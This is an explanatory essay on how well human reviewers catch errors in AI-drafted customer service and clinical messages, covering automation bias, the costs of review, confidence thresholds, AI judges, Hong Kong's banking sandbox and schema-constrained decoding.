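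There is little evidence on error detection in customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which agents who used AI answered faster and wrote a larger share of the messages in each chat. Their customers wrote shorter, simpler messages and uploaded fewer pictures. These results do not measure the accuracy of the answers, but they suggest that review may be harder, because a customer who contributes less gives the agent fewer facts that could contradict the draft.

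### Why competent people miss errors

Most of these reviewers knew enough to recognise the errors they missed, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain why they missed them. Psychologists have described several other causes, which often act together.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, and Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that it affects experts as well as novices. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7%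 to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The same review reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. An airline that makes its agents open a second program to find the cancellation time therefore takes up their time and makes automation bias more likely.

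Attention also declines when people monitor something for a long time and little happens, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Biro and colleagues suggested it as one reason the doctors in their study missed errors. The effect is difficult to study in a short experiment. In a recruitment experiment by the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of the main task. But unaided participants spent about 20 seconds on each decision and finished the task in around 11 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate reviewers are late in a shift.

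Rare errors may be harder to catch than common ones. If one draft in 200 is wrong, an agent who reads forty an hour meets an error every five hours on average, and learns that the next draft is almost certainly fine. Errors were far more common in the experiments, where 4 of the 18 drafts shown to the doctors and 12 of the 40 suggestions shown to the radiologists were wrong. If reviewers check less carefully as errors become rarer, these experiments understate the share of errors that reviewers would miss at a company whose model is usually right.

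Anchoring means staying too close to a given starting point, as Chen's oncologists did with the drafts. In the airline example, the draft treats the case as a question about the 24-hour rule and states that rule correctly. An agent may check the rule against the written policy, find that it matches, and stop there. An agent writing from scratch would be more likely to ask how long the customer had waited, because they couldn't write the answer without knowing that.

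Omissions are also hard for reviewers to catch, because the draft contains no wrong text to notice. The guardrails researchers attribute the difficulty to the extra work involved, since a busy clinician has to think of a checklist unprompted as well as answer the message. Omissions are common in AI-written medical text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written notes on medical consultations in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

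Even so, people may catch omissions more often than this explanation implies. Fox and colleagues point out that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although four drafts are too few to settle much. Language models that check other models' notes are more clearly weak at finding omissions. In Fox's tests, they performed close to chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed, but did much better when a fact had been added or altered. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts that the note should contain and then looked for each one, but the better of two such methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. A refund reviewer could use a similar list (amount, fee, date of payment) that is short enough to memorize.

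### Whether better models make worse reviewers

Several of these mechanisms suggest that reviewers become less careful as the AI improves. Dell'Acqua models this mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Suppose that a right decision is worth 1 to a reviewer and that checking properly takes effort *C*, between 0 and 1/2. A reviewer who weighs the two will check only if the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than *C*. As the machine gets more accurate, more cases fall below that threshold and the reviewer accepts them unchecked, including some that the machine got wrong. In Dell'Acqua's model, a moderately accurate machine can therefore lead to worse joint decisions than a useless one, which makes the reviewer check everything. The model assumes for simplicity that a person who checks is always right, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension would remain if checking only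 made people more accurate.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications and picked out the applicants who were good at mathematics. Dell'Acqua knew every applicant's real test score. One group of recruiters had AI advice that was right about 85% of the time, another had advice that was right about 75% of the time, a third had perfect advice as a benchmark, and a control group had none. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and had 12 practice rounds before the 32 that counted.

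The recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the control group, which averaged 20 seconds. Those with the better AI spent slightly less time than the control group, and they followed the AI's advice in 74% of cases, compared with 53% for those with the weaker AI. So the better AI made people work less hard than the weaker one did.

The evidence that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions is much weaker. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's tables that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The weaker AI group does better only on a ten-point score that also includes the recruiters' confidence, and that result is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending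 on the controls). Collins doubts that it would replicate. He also notes that the two groups read differently worded praise of their AI, such as "very well" and "well", which may have had some effect.

Collins draws the opposite lesson from the experiment. The better AI was right 85% of the time alone, and the recruiters who worked with it lowered that by about 11 points by overruling correct advice. Reviewers of customer messages can do the same, for instance by changing a correct $345 to $420 because the customer sounds upset. The full effect of human review is therefore the errors reviewers remove minus the errors they introduce.

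Even if better models make reviewers careless, more errors won't necessarily reach customers. The share of messages that go out wrong is *e* × *m*, where *e* is the share of drafts with an error and *m* is the share of those errors that reviewers miss. If *m* is already two thirds, as it was for Biro's doctors, it can rise by at most half, to 1. So a new model that makes half as many errors would reduce the number that get through even if the reviewers stopped reading the drafts. With reviewers like Biro's doctors, carelessness could cancel out the improvement only if the new model made at most a third fewer errors. If reviewers had been catching more of the errors, carelessness could cancel out a larger improvement.

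### False reassurance and misplaced blame

A legal duty to review may do some harm if reviewers miss most errors. Ben Green made this case in 2022 about rules that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that lawmakers are willing to permit risky systems because a person will supervise them, but people supervise them poorly, so the protection barely exists. The requirement also makes a system look responsible and discourages people from asking whether it should be used at all. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

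California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on a clinic's AI-written messages unless a provider reads them first. If that provider performs like the doctors in Biro's study, patients will get messages with no disclaimer and with only about a third of the serious errors caught. The law doesn't require clinics to report how many errors their reviewers catch.

Whether the requirement helps depends on what lawmakers would do without it. If they would insist on thorough testing or forbid the system, a weak requirement does harm by replacing a strong one. If they would do nothing, catching a third of the errors is better than catching none. For customer service, I think they would more likely do nothing, since most countries have no specific rule on reviewing messages. Inside a company, though, Green's worry is realistic, because a manager who believes that the agents will catch mistakes has less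 reason to pay for tests of the chatbot.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person, such as a reviewer, who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. The person shields the technology and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

Customers have little to fear from this, since the courts in the Air Canada and Aesthetify cases held the company responsible. Within the company, however, the blame shifts to the agent. The airline's agent gets the warning for sending the $420 email, although somebody else chose the model, set the target of forty drafts an hour and left the booking times off the screen. This is unfair, and it also makes the problem harder to fix. If the airline records the incident as the agent's mistake, it will retrain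 the agent and leave the screen unchanged for the next one.

One argument for requiring review is that it deters careless deployment, because a company that has to pay someone to read each message will hesitate before automating a million of them. This is plausible, but the deterrent is the cost of reviewing, so it would work equally well if reviewers caught no errors. The argument would be stronger if reviewers could also refuse to work with a bad system.

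Reviewers' corrections also help the company improve the model, even if reviewers don't catch every error, because one correction can prevent the same mistake in thousands of later messages. But these corrections cover only the errors that reviewers noticed. If the company treats every sent message as an example of a good reply, it will also teach the model the errors they missed, including those in drafts that somebody edited and approved.

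The third reply is that the experiments tested badly designed review, and that companies can design it better. Several teams have tested ways to improve it.

### Remedies and how they performed

The simplest remedy is to show the evidence next to the claim it supports. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people trust the AI's suggestions more, whether or not the suggestions were correct. Links to sources helped people accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones, because readers could check the AI's text against something the model hadn't written.

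A source helps only if it is the right one and somebody opens it. The policy page alone might only reassure an agent reading the $420 draft. In 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a government report that cited nonexistent works. The firm had approved the report, though anyone who looked up those references would have found the problem.

A more demanding remedy is to make reviewers think before they accept the AI's answer, for instance by having them give their own answer first. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, these steps reduced overreliance on AI, but people found the most effective ones frustrating.

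*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that hiding a model's answers from people can make them less accurate when the model is right. On 122 questions that the model was unsure about, showing people its two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. This imbalance disappeared among other participants, who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. But on the questions the model had got right, they were 25.1 points less accurate than people who had seen the candidate answers.

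The trade-off looks better for refunds. The airline could have the agent enter the amount due before the draft appears, and software could hold the message if the two amounts differ. An agent who enters $345 then doesn't have to spot a different amount in a polite, fluent email. This takes longer than reading the draft, and ordinary code would still be more reliable for such a simple calculation.

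Prompts that only ask people to think harder have worked less well. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written drafts along with the AI's plans for writing them. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

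The paper's abstract says that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered it accepted fewer wrong drafts than people who answered the what-if question. But neither group differed reliably from the control group, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to add such a question. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, people who answered the assumptions question were less accurate than people who answered no question. This contradicts the raw figures so directly that the outcome may have been coded backwards. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) also cites a trial with medical students in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors.

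A company can also mix drafts it knows to be wrong into the agents' queue, record who catches them, and stop the rest before they reach a customer. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays. In principle, this makes errors less rare and gives agents a reason to keep looking. Biro's and Ghosh's teams planted errors to measure reviewers, so their results don't show whether the method makes people more careful.

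Planting drafts with known errors would tell the company what share of errors its reviewers catch. If they catch a third of the planted drafts, the company needs about 100 to estimate that rate to within nine percentage points either way. A single reviewer who received one planted draft each working day would take about five months to get through 100. Ten reviewers would take two weeks, which is enough to judge the review process, but each would have seen only ten planted drafts, too few to judge them individually.

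## What it costs to review every message, and how firms choose which to review

Once a company knows what share of errors its reviewers catch, it can work out whether review is worth the money. Suppose the airline's model writes 10,000 drafts a day and an agent needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 333 hours a day, which is about 48 people working seven hours each. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, reviewers who catch 60% of those 200 errors stop 120 and send the other 80.

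The airline could instead have people read only a fifth of the drafts. How many errors this lets through depends on how it picks those drafts.

| What people review | Hours a day | Errors caught | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Every draft, catching 60% of errors | 333 | 120 | 80 |
| A random fifth, catching 60% | 67 | 24 | 176 |
| The riskiest fifth, which holds 70% of all errors, catching 60% | 67 | 84 | 116 |
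| The riskiest fifth, catching 80% | 67 | 112 | 88 |

Reviewers who have less to read may read it more closely. If that raises their detection rate to 80%, reviewing only the riskiest fifth of drafts would catch almost as many errors as reviewing all of them. The 80% rate is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because people probably check more carefully when errors are common, and 7% of drafts in the riskiest fifth are wrong, compared with 2% of all drafts. Even if closer reading took four minutes a draft, reviewing that fifth would take only 133 hours.

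The assumption that the riskiest fifth of messages contains 70% of the errors matters more. If it contained only 40%, reviewers who caught 60% of those would stop 48 errors a day, and the other 152 would reach customers.

### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing a draft pays, on average, when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the chance that the draft contains an error, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is the loss the error would cause and *c* is the cost of the review. If a review costs $1, which is two minutes at $30 an hour, the airline's figures give 0.02 × 0.6 × *L* > $1. The loss per error has to exceed about $83.

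Sending the $420 draft would cost the airline $75, so by this rule it shouldn't pay people to read every message to catch errors of that size. But the break-even point depends on how likely a draft is to be wrong. In the riskiest fifth of drafts, 7% are wrong, and review saves money if an error costs more than $24. In the other four fifths, 0.75% are wrong, and review saves money only if an error costs more than $222. An airline whose errors typically cost $75 should review the riskiest fifth and send the rest without review.

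The threshold also depends on how many errors the reviewers catch and how many the model makes. If the airline's agents caught only a third of the errors, as Biro's doctors did, the loss would have to exceed $150 for full review to pay. If they caught 60% and a better model got one draft in 200 wrong, the loss would have to exceed $333. Full review therefore becomes harder to justify on cost as models improve, even if the reviewers stay just as careful.

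The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If they spoil 0.5% of the 9,800 correct drafts, they create 49 new errors a day, and full review removes a net 71 errors instead of 120. The result also depends on whose losses *L* includes. When the model wrongly charges a customer the $75 fee and the customer never notices, the airline makes money from the mistake. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore review too little from the customers' point of view.

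### Rare errors that cost a great deal

Estimating *L* as an average of past errors can miss the rare ones that cost the most. Suppose 199 of the airline's 200 daily errors cost $20 each and one costs $20,000, perhaps because wrong advice about a visa leaves a family stranded. The true average is about $120, well above the $83 threshold. But an analyst who estimates it from 50 past errors has a 78% chance of seeing only $20 errors, and would then conclude that the average is $20 and that review costs more than it saves.

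Even the true average can mislead, because reviewers may be worse at catching the expensive errors. Most of Biro's doctors missed the life-threatening error. If the airline's reviewers catch 60% of the $20 errors but only 25% of the $20,000 ones, full review costs $10,000 a day and prevents about $7,400 in losses. Multiplying the overall averages would put the prevented losses at $14,400 and make the review look profitable.

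A company can avoid both mistakes by doing the calculation separately for each kind of message. If 100 of the airline's daily drafts give visa advice and the $20,000 error is always among them, reviewing those 100 costs $100 and prevents $5,000 of losses on average, even at the poor detection rate. The reviews would still save the airline money if each one took half an hour.

### What drafts do to working time

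Reviewing AI drafts always takes more time than sending them unread, but it might take less time than having people write every reply themselves. Researchers have mostly made the second comparison.

The early hospital trials found that AI drafts saved little or no time. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied 162 clinicians at Stanford over five weeks in 2023. On average, a clinician used the AI's draft for 20% of the replies that had one. The time per reply rose by 12 seconds, which could easily be chance. Clinicians nevertheless reported a lower mental workload, with scores falling from 61 to 47 out of 100, although fewer than half of them completed both surveys and the trial had no control group.

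*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 physicians in San Diego who volunteered to use AI-drafted replies with 70 colleagues who did not have them. The drafts increased the time physicians spent reading before they began a reply by 21.8% and made the replies 17.9% longer. The time spent writing didn't change reliably.

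In a later trial in the Netherlands, doctors who used AI drafts spent less time writing but more time reading, and the total barely changed. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies from a university hospital in Groningen. Doctors started from the draft in 58% of cases, but in more than half of those they kept hardly any of its wording. When they kept a fair part of it, they wrote for 74 seconds instead of 88 but spent 53 seconds reading beforehand instead of 34. A typical reply took 153 seconds in total with the draft and 157 without it. The doctors chose when to use a draft, so the two sets of messages may have differed in difficulty. Across the 35 studies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, measured time savings were also inconsistent, although many clinicians felt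 that the drafts had lightened their work.

Customer service has seen larger gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) covers 5,172 support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as colleagues with more than six months did without it. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents remained faster than before during outages, when the assistant suggested nothing, so part of the improvement came from learning.

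Alibaba's agents saved much less time. *Generative AI in Action* reports a randomised experiment covering 5,940 agents in their first year and about 2.56 million chats. Access to an AI assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or less than six seconds, and customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Again the weakest agents gained most. The fifth with the lowest past ratings shortened their chats by 5.9% and got better ratings, while the top fifth got worse ratings and slightly more repeat contacts. Some of this contrast may be chance, since people who have an unusually good or bad month tend to move back towards the average in the next. Comparing them with agents who had no assistant should have removed much of that effect.

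These results are a problem for prior approval, because the agents who save the most time with AI drafts know the least and are also likely to be the worst at spotting a false policy. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated agents used the AI's suggestions in 39% of chats, compared with 18% for the highest-rated. Agents overall sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them, and unedited use rose over the four weeks while edited use stayed level. Agents may save some of their time by checking less. The steady rate of repeat contacts suggests that this did no great harm at Alibaba, but a customer who believes a false answer has no reason to come back within three days.

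All these systems are more than two years old. A newer model's drafts may need less editing, which would reduce the time people spend writing. The time they spend reading would fall only if they checked less or had better checking tools.

### Choosing drafts by topic, amount and customer

The simplest way to select drafts is by topic. In the Stanford trial that Garcia and colleagues studied, a cheaper model sorted each patient's message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork) before a stronger model wrote the reply. An airline could sort its messages the same way and hold every draft about visas, medical needs or refunds. But a message that asks about baggage and mentions a cancelled ticket in the last line may be sorted under baggage. A list of risky topics also misses any risk that nobody anticipated. Cursor's invented policy came in reply to a question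 about being logged out, which looks like routine technical support.

Selecting messages for review by the amount of money at stake is easy to automate and puts the most expensive single mistakes in front of a person. The software should take the amount from the booking record, not the draft, because a draft that promises "a full refund" may not contain a figure. But small errors can add up without any single draft reaching the review threshold. A model that gives away $20 in each of 1,000 messages costs the airline as much as one $20,000 mistake.

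A company can also look for signs that a customer is vulnerable, such as a mention of a death, an illness, debt or difficulty understanding earlier messages. The same $75 error does more harm to someone who can't pay the rent, and such a customer may be less able to dispute it. The reply to Jake Moffatt's question about bereavement fares would have been an obvious one to hold for review. But many people in difficulty don't mention it to an airline, so a search for words like "died" will miss them. It will also pick out customers whose phone has died. A model that reads the whole message would do better, but the company would then be guessing at people's health and finances, which some customers would resent.

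### Confidence thresholds

Firms can also send a draft to a person whenever the model's confidence in it falls below a set level. Engineers can calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. They can also have the model state its confidence as a number, or have it generate several answers to the same question and check whether the answers agree.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (October 2025) describes a supervised test programme in which banks tried some of these methods. One bank had a model decide whether two pieces of information referred to the same customer. The model could answer "not sure", but it often gave that answer wrongly because its training data contained too few ambiguous cases. The bank added a threshold that flagged uncertain cases for compliance experts, and used the experts'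 decisions to improve the model. Another method, which the regulator lists as a defence against misinformation, is to have models score their factual statements so that software can pass the low-scoring ones to a person. The regulator gives no figures for how many errors either method catches.

The usual test of a confidence score is calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 900 of every 1,000 drafts it scores at 90% should be correct. If only 700 are correct, the model is overconfident, and a company that relied on the scores would send three times as many errors as it expected.

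A confidence threshold helps firms choose which drafts to review only if wrong drafts tend to score lower than correct ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. If a model gives every draft a confidence of 98%, and 98% of the drafts are correct, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help reviewers find the wrong drafts because every draft has the same score.

The $420 draft might well score high even if nothing compared 30 hours with 24, because most refund emails that cite a 24-hour rule go on to promise a full refund. If the airline generated five versions of the email, all five might promise $420. A wrong draft that scores above the threshold goes to the customer without the review that a low-scoring draft would get.

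Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word, is a common way to reduce hallucinations, but it can make agreement between answers even less informative. One bank in the Hong Kong programme lowered the temperature to between 0.1 and 0.3. At that setting a model rarely strays from its most likely answer. If that answer is wrong, the model will repeat it almost every time and appear confident.

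### Estimating the errors that nobody reviews

However a company selects drafts for review, reading only those drafts can't show how many errors are in the rest. For example, an airline might assume that the riskiest fifth of its drafts contains 70% of the errors. Reviewers can count the errors they find in that fifth, but they can't check the 70% figure without knowing the total, and most of the drafts go out unread.

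Firms can find out which errors their selection method misses by checking a random sample of the unreviewed messages. The sample has to be random because choosing messages any other way, such as by complaints or low confidence, would also favour certain kinds of error. An auditor can read the messages after they are sent, so the check doesn't delay replies.

In the airline example, one auditor could check 200 of the 8,000 messages that go unreviewed each day, at two minutes each. Over 20 working days, the auditor would check 4,000 messages containing about 30 errors, and would find 18 of them at a 60% detection rate. After correcting for the missed errors and allowing for chance, the airline could conclude that between 0.4% and 1.2% of its unreviewed messages are wrong, or roughly 35 to 95 a day. This range is wide but would be enough to show whether the selection method is working. To make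 the correction, the airline needs to know the auditor's detection rate, which it can measure by planting known errors. It could also give the auditor more time per message and accept a smaller sample.

If an auditor reads 300 messages and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about three divided by the sample size. At a 1% error rate, the airline would send 80 wrong messages a day, as many as it would under full review.

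Random sampling also helps keep the selection method up to date. Suppose the airline updates its list of risky topics every month from the errors its reviewers found. If they read only drafts about topics on the list, they find errors only in those topics, and the list seems right. If baggage isn't on the list, a new kind of error in baggage messages could continue for months until somebody complained.

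### From approving messages to monitoring the system

As a company grows more confident in a system, it can check the system as a whole instead of approving each message. Hong Kong's banks have a particular reason to prepare for this, since their regulator asks for a human in the loop only during the "early stage" of a customer-facing application. Ten banks took part in the first round of the regulator's test programme, called a sandbox, with 15 projects chosen from more than 40 proposals.

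These banks dealt with hallucination mostly through measures that act before anyone sees the text. One sample prompt restricts a chatbot to the product information in its input and supplies a fixed apology and a phone number for questions the information doesn't answer. Another has the model list the factsheet sentences that support its reply. The banks also gave models access to current documents and trained them further on banking material. They found that prompts reduced hallucination but couldn't guarantee accuracy, and that high-stakes uses needed several measures together.

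The Hong Kong Monetary Authority lists the hallucination rate as an example measure for chatbots, but it publishes no such rate for any of the trials. It does report that banks cut the time for preparing reports on suspicious transactions by 30% to 80%, and that users rated 86% of outputs favourably. As with Biro's doctors, favourable ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

The strongest claim came from HSBC (2025), which tested a customer chatbot in the sandbox. Its head of digital channels and AI said that the tests had "confirmed its feasibility in autonomously handling customer interactions without requiring escalation to human agents". The bank had run internal experiments on simulated conversations, and its announcement gives no error rate. A conversation can end without escalation even when the chatbot gave a wrong answer that the system failed to detect, so only checking the answers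 can show whether they were correct. HSBC also said that the chatbot's benefits depended on "proper risk assessment and appropriate controls".

To show how well a system performs live, a firm would need an error rate from a random sample of conversations with real customers, preferably with serious errors counted separately. Alibaba's experiment came closer to this than the bank trials did, because it followed real chats and counted how many customers had to return, but that count is only an indirect sign of whether the answers were right. HSBC has since been more cautious in public. When it announced a partnership with Google Cloud in 2026, it described AI that would help its relationship managers advise wealthy clients, and its chief executive spoke of keeping human judgement and accountability "at the core".

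According to the Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating A.I. Innovation*, the sandbox's second round has 27 projects from 20 banks, with trials that began in early 2026. Some of the projects use AI to check the quality of AI-generated output automatically. The first round had already tried a version of this for evaluating models. A second model, the judge, receives the text, a list of criteria and a scoring guide, and returns a score for each criterion with a short reason.

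A judge costs far less per message than a person, so it could check all 10,000 of the airline's drafts and pass the suspicious ones to reviewers. Suppose it flags 70% of the wrong drafts and 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers would then read 630 drafts, 140 of them wrong, in 21 hours a day instead of the 67 needed to review the riskiest fifth. If they caught 60% of those errors, the airline would send 116 errors, the same number as when people reviewed the riskiest fifth, with less than a third of the work.

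It is unclear whether a judge can reach those rates, and the airline would have to measure them on its own messages. A judge built on a similar model may accept the same false policy, and models have done poorly at detecting omissions. If the judge misses the errors that the writing model is most confident about, it will catch few drafts like the $420 one. The airline would still need to check a random sample of the drafts that the judge passed.

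Hong Kong's financial regulators have now opened the sandbox to securities firms, insurers, pension providers and payment companies. The HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) encourages participants to use AI to validate AI output, but describes the trials as a place for "experimentation, learning, and early validation" and not for large-scale use. Applications closed on 30 June 2026 and a trial generally takes six to eight months from selection, so final reports are unlikely before early 2027. Admission doesn't mean a regulator endorses the system, and a firm that wants to use it with customers afterwards still has to follow the established procedures for adopting new technology.

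## Checking form and facts with fixed rules

A model that judges another model's drafts can be wrong, so a company has to keep measuring how often that happens. Ordinary software can answer some questions about a draft without a judge, for example by looking up whether a booking number exists.

### What deterministic validation is

Deterministic validation gives the same verdict whenever the input is the same. The input is everything the code reads, including the draft, the customer's record, the current version of the rules and, for some rules, the date. The same draft may therefore get a different verdict after the airline corrects a booking record. An engineer who has kept all the inputs can rerun the check a year later and find out why it passed a draft.

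The rule also has to be explicit, so that someone reading the code can work out which drafts will pass. A model acting as judge doesn't meet this condition, even if it always gives the same draft the same verdict. Nobody can tell from an instruction like "check that the refund is correct" whether the model will pass the next draft.

### Repeatable models and output drift

Some companies try to make the model write the same reply whenever it gets the same input. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured how far this works in finance. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about three banks' annual filings, writing structured summaries for clients, and turning questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total.

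At temperature 0, the two smallest models gave identical output on all 16 runs of every task. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, gave identical output in only 12.5% of runs. Output can vary even at this setting because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch slightly changes the calculated probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model outputs. Khatchadourian and Franco cite work by Thinking Machines Lab that identified batch size as the main cause.

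They conclude that small models suit regulated work better. But the study included only one model as large as GPT-OSS-120B, so it can't show that size caused the variation. They also say they measured "repeatability, not correctness". If the most likely refund email promises $420, a perfectly repeatable model will promise $420 on all 16 runs, whether or not that amount is correct.

A model that always gives the same output for the same input helps a bank show an auditor how it produced a letter, and helps an engineer reproduce a mistake. But customers rarely write identical messages, and the model may give a different answer when a customer rephrases a question. Deterministic validation code applies the same rules however the model words its reply.

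### The argument for fixed checks

The argument for relying on such checks has three premises:

1. A company can state some properties of a message exactly.
2. Code tests those properties in the same way every time.
3. Those properties include the errors that cost the most.

A company can state some properties of a message exactly, such as whether an amount equals the fare in the booking record.

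Code also checks consistently, apart from crashes and missing data. It compares the ten-thousandth amount of the day just as it compared the first, without the lapses of attention that affect human reviewers. But it repeats mistakes just as consistently. If a programmer writes the wrong fee into a rule, the rule will give the wrong result for every message that involves the fee until somebody notices.

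The real dispute is over whether the costliest errors are among those that code can test. Many expensive errors in customer service do involve figures, dates and account numbers. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, recommend tests at the point of output for critical information, and give credit card numbers as an example. The last digit of a card number is calculated from the others, so code can detect most mistyped numbers without consulting any record. (A number that passes may still belong to somebody else.)

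But to catch the best-known failures the first time, a company would have had to anticipate them. Cursor's invented one-device policy contained no figure to check against a customer's record. Air Canada's chatbot was wrong about who could claim a fare, and the most dangerous draft in Biro's study was wrong about what a child's symptoms meant. A company could have written a rule against any of these errors after seeing it, as the cosmetic clinic did.

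So the claim may hold for some companies and not others. Benthall and Clark, who both work for a company that sells AI governance software, doubt that general performance, however good, can validate a model for one company's particular use. The same caution applies to a set of checks. An insurer whose worst errors are wrong claim amounts can expect much more from them than a clinic that gives advice on symptoms.

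### How a schema restricts what the model can write

A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values that an output must have. Most schemas for language models describe JSON, a text format in which every value has a named field. The airline's schema for a refund message might require these:

- *booking_reference*, exactly six letters or digits
- *refund_type*, one of "full", "partial" or "none"
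- *refund_amount*, a number that isn't negative
- *payment_date*, a date
- *message*, the text of the email

The simplest way to use a schema is to let the model finish and then test the result. Constrained decoding instead enforces the schema while the model writes:

1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token.
2. A separate program, the constraint engine, works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output.
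3. The engine sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which engineers call masking, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 100%.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, and the process starts again.

Suppose the model has reached the value of *refund_type* for the customer who cancelled after 30 hours. For simplicity, treat each word as one token.

| Next word | Model's probability | Does the schema allow it? | Probability after masking |
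|---|---|---|---|
| full | 60% | Yes | 80% |
| complete | 25% | No | 0% |
| partial | 10% | Yes | 13% |
| none | 5% | Yes | 7% |

The permitted words together had 75% of the probability, so the engine divides each word's probability by 0.75. This raises the chance of the right answer, "partial", from 10% to 13%, and of the wrong answer, "full", from 60% to 80%. The schema excludes "complete" because it isn't on the list, but permits both "full" and "partial".

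A schema leaves the model no choice over many parts of its output. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an output with a single field for the answer. The schema fixes every bracket, quotation mark and letter of the field name, and the model supplies only the answer.

### How well the engines support real schemas

Constrained decoding guarantees valid output only if the engine has implemented the schema correctly. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on nearly 10,000 schemas, most from real software projects. On schemas for function calls, which are the instructions a model sends to other software, the engines produced valid output for 86% to 96% of schemas. On a set of hard schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the best engine did so for 41%.

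The engines also failed in different ways. OpenAI's accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but its output was valid for all of those. XGrammar, an open-source engine, accepted far more, but it let through at least one invalid output in 38 of the 45 categories in an official set of tests. A company that uses such an engine still has to test the finished output. An engine can also be too strict and block valid output, which is harder to notice because the model writes something else instead.

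These results date from January 2025, and developers may have improved the engines since. They also matter little for short messages. The airline's schema has five fields, and Geng and colleagues excluded schemas with fewer than ten from their experiments because they were too easy.

### Whether constraints make the answers worse

Researchers have disagreed about whether forcing a model to follow a format makes its answers less accurate. Geng and colleagues found small gains. With one 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 80.1% without constraints to between 81.6% and 83.8% with them, depending on the engine used. But they also describe how a constraint could cause an error. If the correct number is 89,000 and the model is about to write it with a comma that the schema forbids, the engine blocks the comma, and the model may then add an extra zero and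 produce 890000.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking can't lower the chance of the right answer if the schema permits that answer and the prompt, the required format and the model's prior reasoning stay the same. The proof uses the same arithmetic as the refund table. The engine divides each permitted token's probability by a number no greater than 1, so a permitted answer's probability can only rise or stay the same.

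The proof is compatible with the comma example because Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. That is fair for software that can't read "89,000". But a customer could have read it easily, so for the customer the constraint turned a right answer into one that is ten times too large. The condition that the schema must permit the right answer also matters in practice. If the airline's programmer had listed only "full" and "none" as refund types, the model could not have given the late customer the right answer.

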